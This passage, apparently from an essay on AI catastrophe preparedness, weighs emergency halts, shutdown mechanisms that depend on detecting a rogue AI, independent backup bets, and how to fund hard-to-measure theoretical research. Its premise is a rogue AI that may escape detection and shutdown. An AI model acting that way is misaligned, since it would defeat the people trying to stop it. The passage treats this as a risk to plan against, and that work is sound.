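Emergency mechanisms are less suited to a sudden catastrophe than they seem, because all of them except scheduled restarts need someone or something to notice it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses an emergency halt to AI development that evidence of an acute risk might trigger, and acknowledges that people interpret such evidence differently. So these mechanisms are mainly for when the danger is visible but people would otherwise argue for too long.

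The entries for agent foundations depend on who finishes the theory. If people finish it, the research is a bet against continuity. But handing the theory to AI half-finished requires the continuity that the bet was meant to do without.

Several bets would work without a government but are hard to set up without one. Somebody has to pay for grain stores, set standards for robots and make power companies install manual switches. Their value therefore depends on what governments do while they still function, and a country that waits for signs of collapse will start too late.

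The columns also show which bets would fail together. Suppose there is a 40% chance that people detect a rogue AI in time, and a shutdown then works half the time. The chance of success is 20%. Adding a second, equally good shutdown mechanism that relies on the same detection raises it to 30%, while adding an independent bet that needs no detection and has a 20% chance of working raises it to 36%. A funder with one shutdown mechanism should therefore usually look next for a bet that doesn't depend on detection.

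### The bias towards what is easy to measure

Supporters of theoretical research could object that tests like these favour physical safeguards, such as pumps and grain stores, over ideas. Engineers can measure how long a shutdown takes, but nobody can predict when researchers will find a concept that might make a superintelligence safe. The most important work may therefore score badly simply because it is new.

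Much of this is true. Alyeska's plan shows how measurement can mislead, because most of its pages were maps and equipment lists, which are easy to check. Countries scored well on pandemic preparedness indexes partly because they had documents that an assessor could count. An AI company that has to report its shutdown time could practise shutting down its simplest model.

Some of the tests don't need measurements. Listing dependencies takes only careful thought, and a mathematician can state in advance which result would make a research programme pointless. Expert judgement is also legitimate, as it is in nuclear certification, if other experts get a real chance to challenge it.

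A bet with an empty box in the table may still be worth funding. Suppose a well-understood project has a 15% chance of working in its scenario, while an untested idea is equally likely to have a 1% or a 40% chance. The untested idea averages 20.5%, so it is the better bet at the same cost and with the same payoff. It is better still if funders can learn from a cheap study which figure is right, because they can then drop the idea if its chance is 1% and expand it if its chance is 40%.

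This suggests using the column on what people can test now to decide how to spend money, but leaving it out of a bet's score. Where good tests exist, funders can pay for large projects and judge them by results. Where there are none, they can set aside a fixed share of the budget for small grants, chosen by people outside the field, and renew each grant only if the researchers have learned something that would have changed their plans if it had turned out differently. This approach will still miss some valuable ideas, especially those that take decades to produce anything people can check. Funders who believe in such an idea can support it anyway, but they should not tell the public that it already provides protection.
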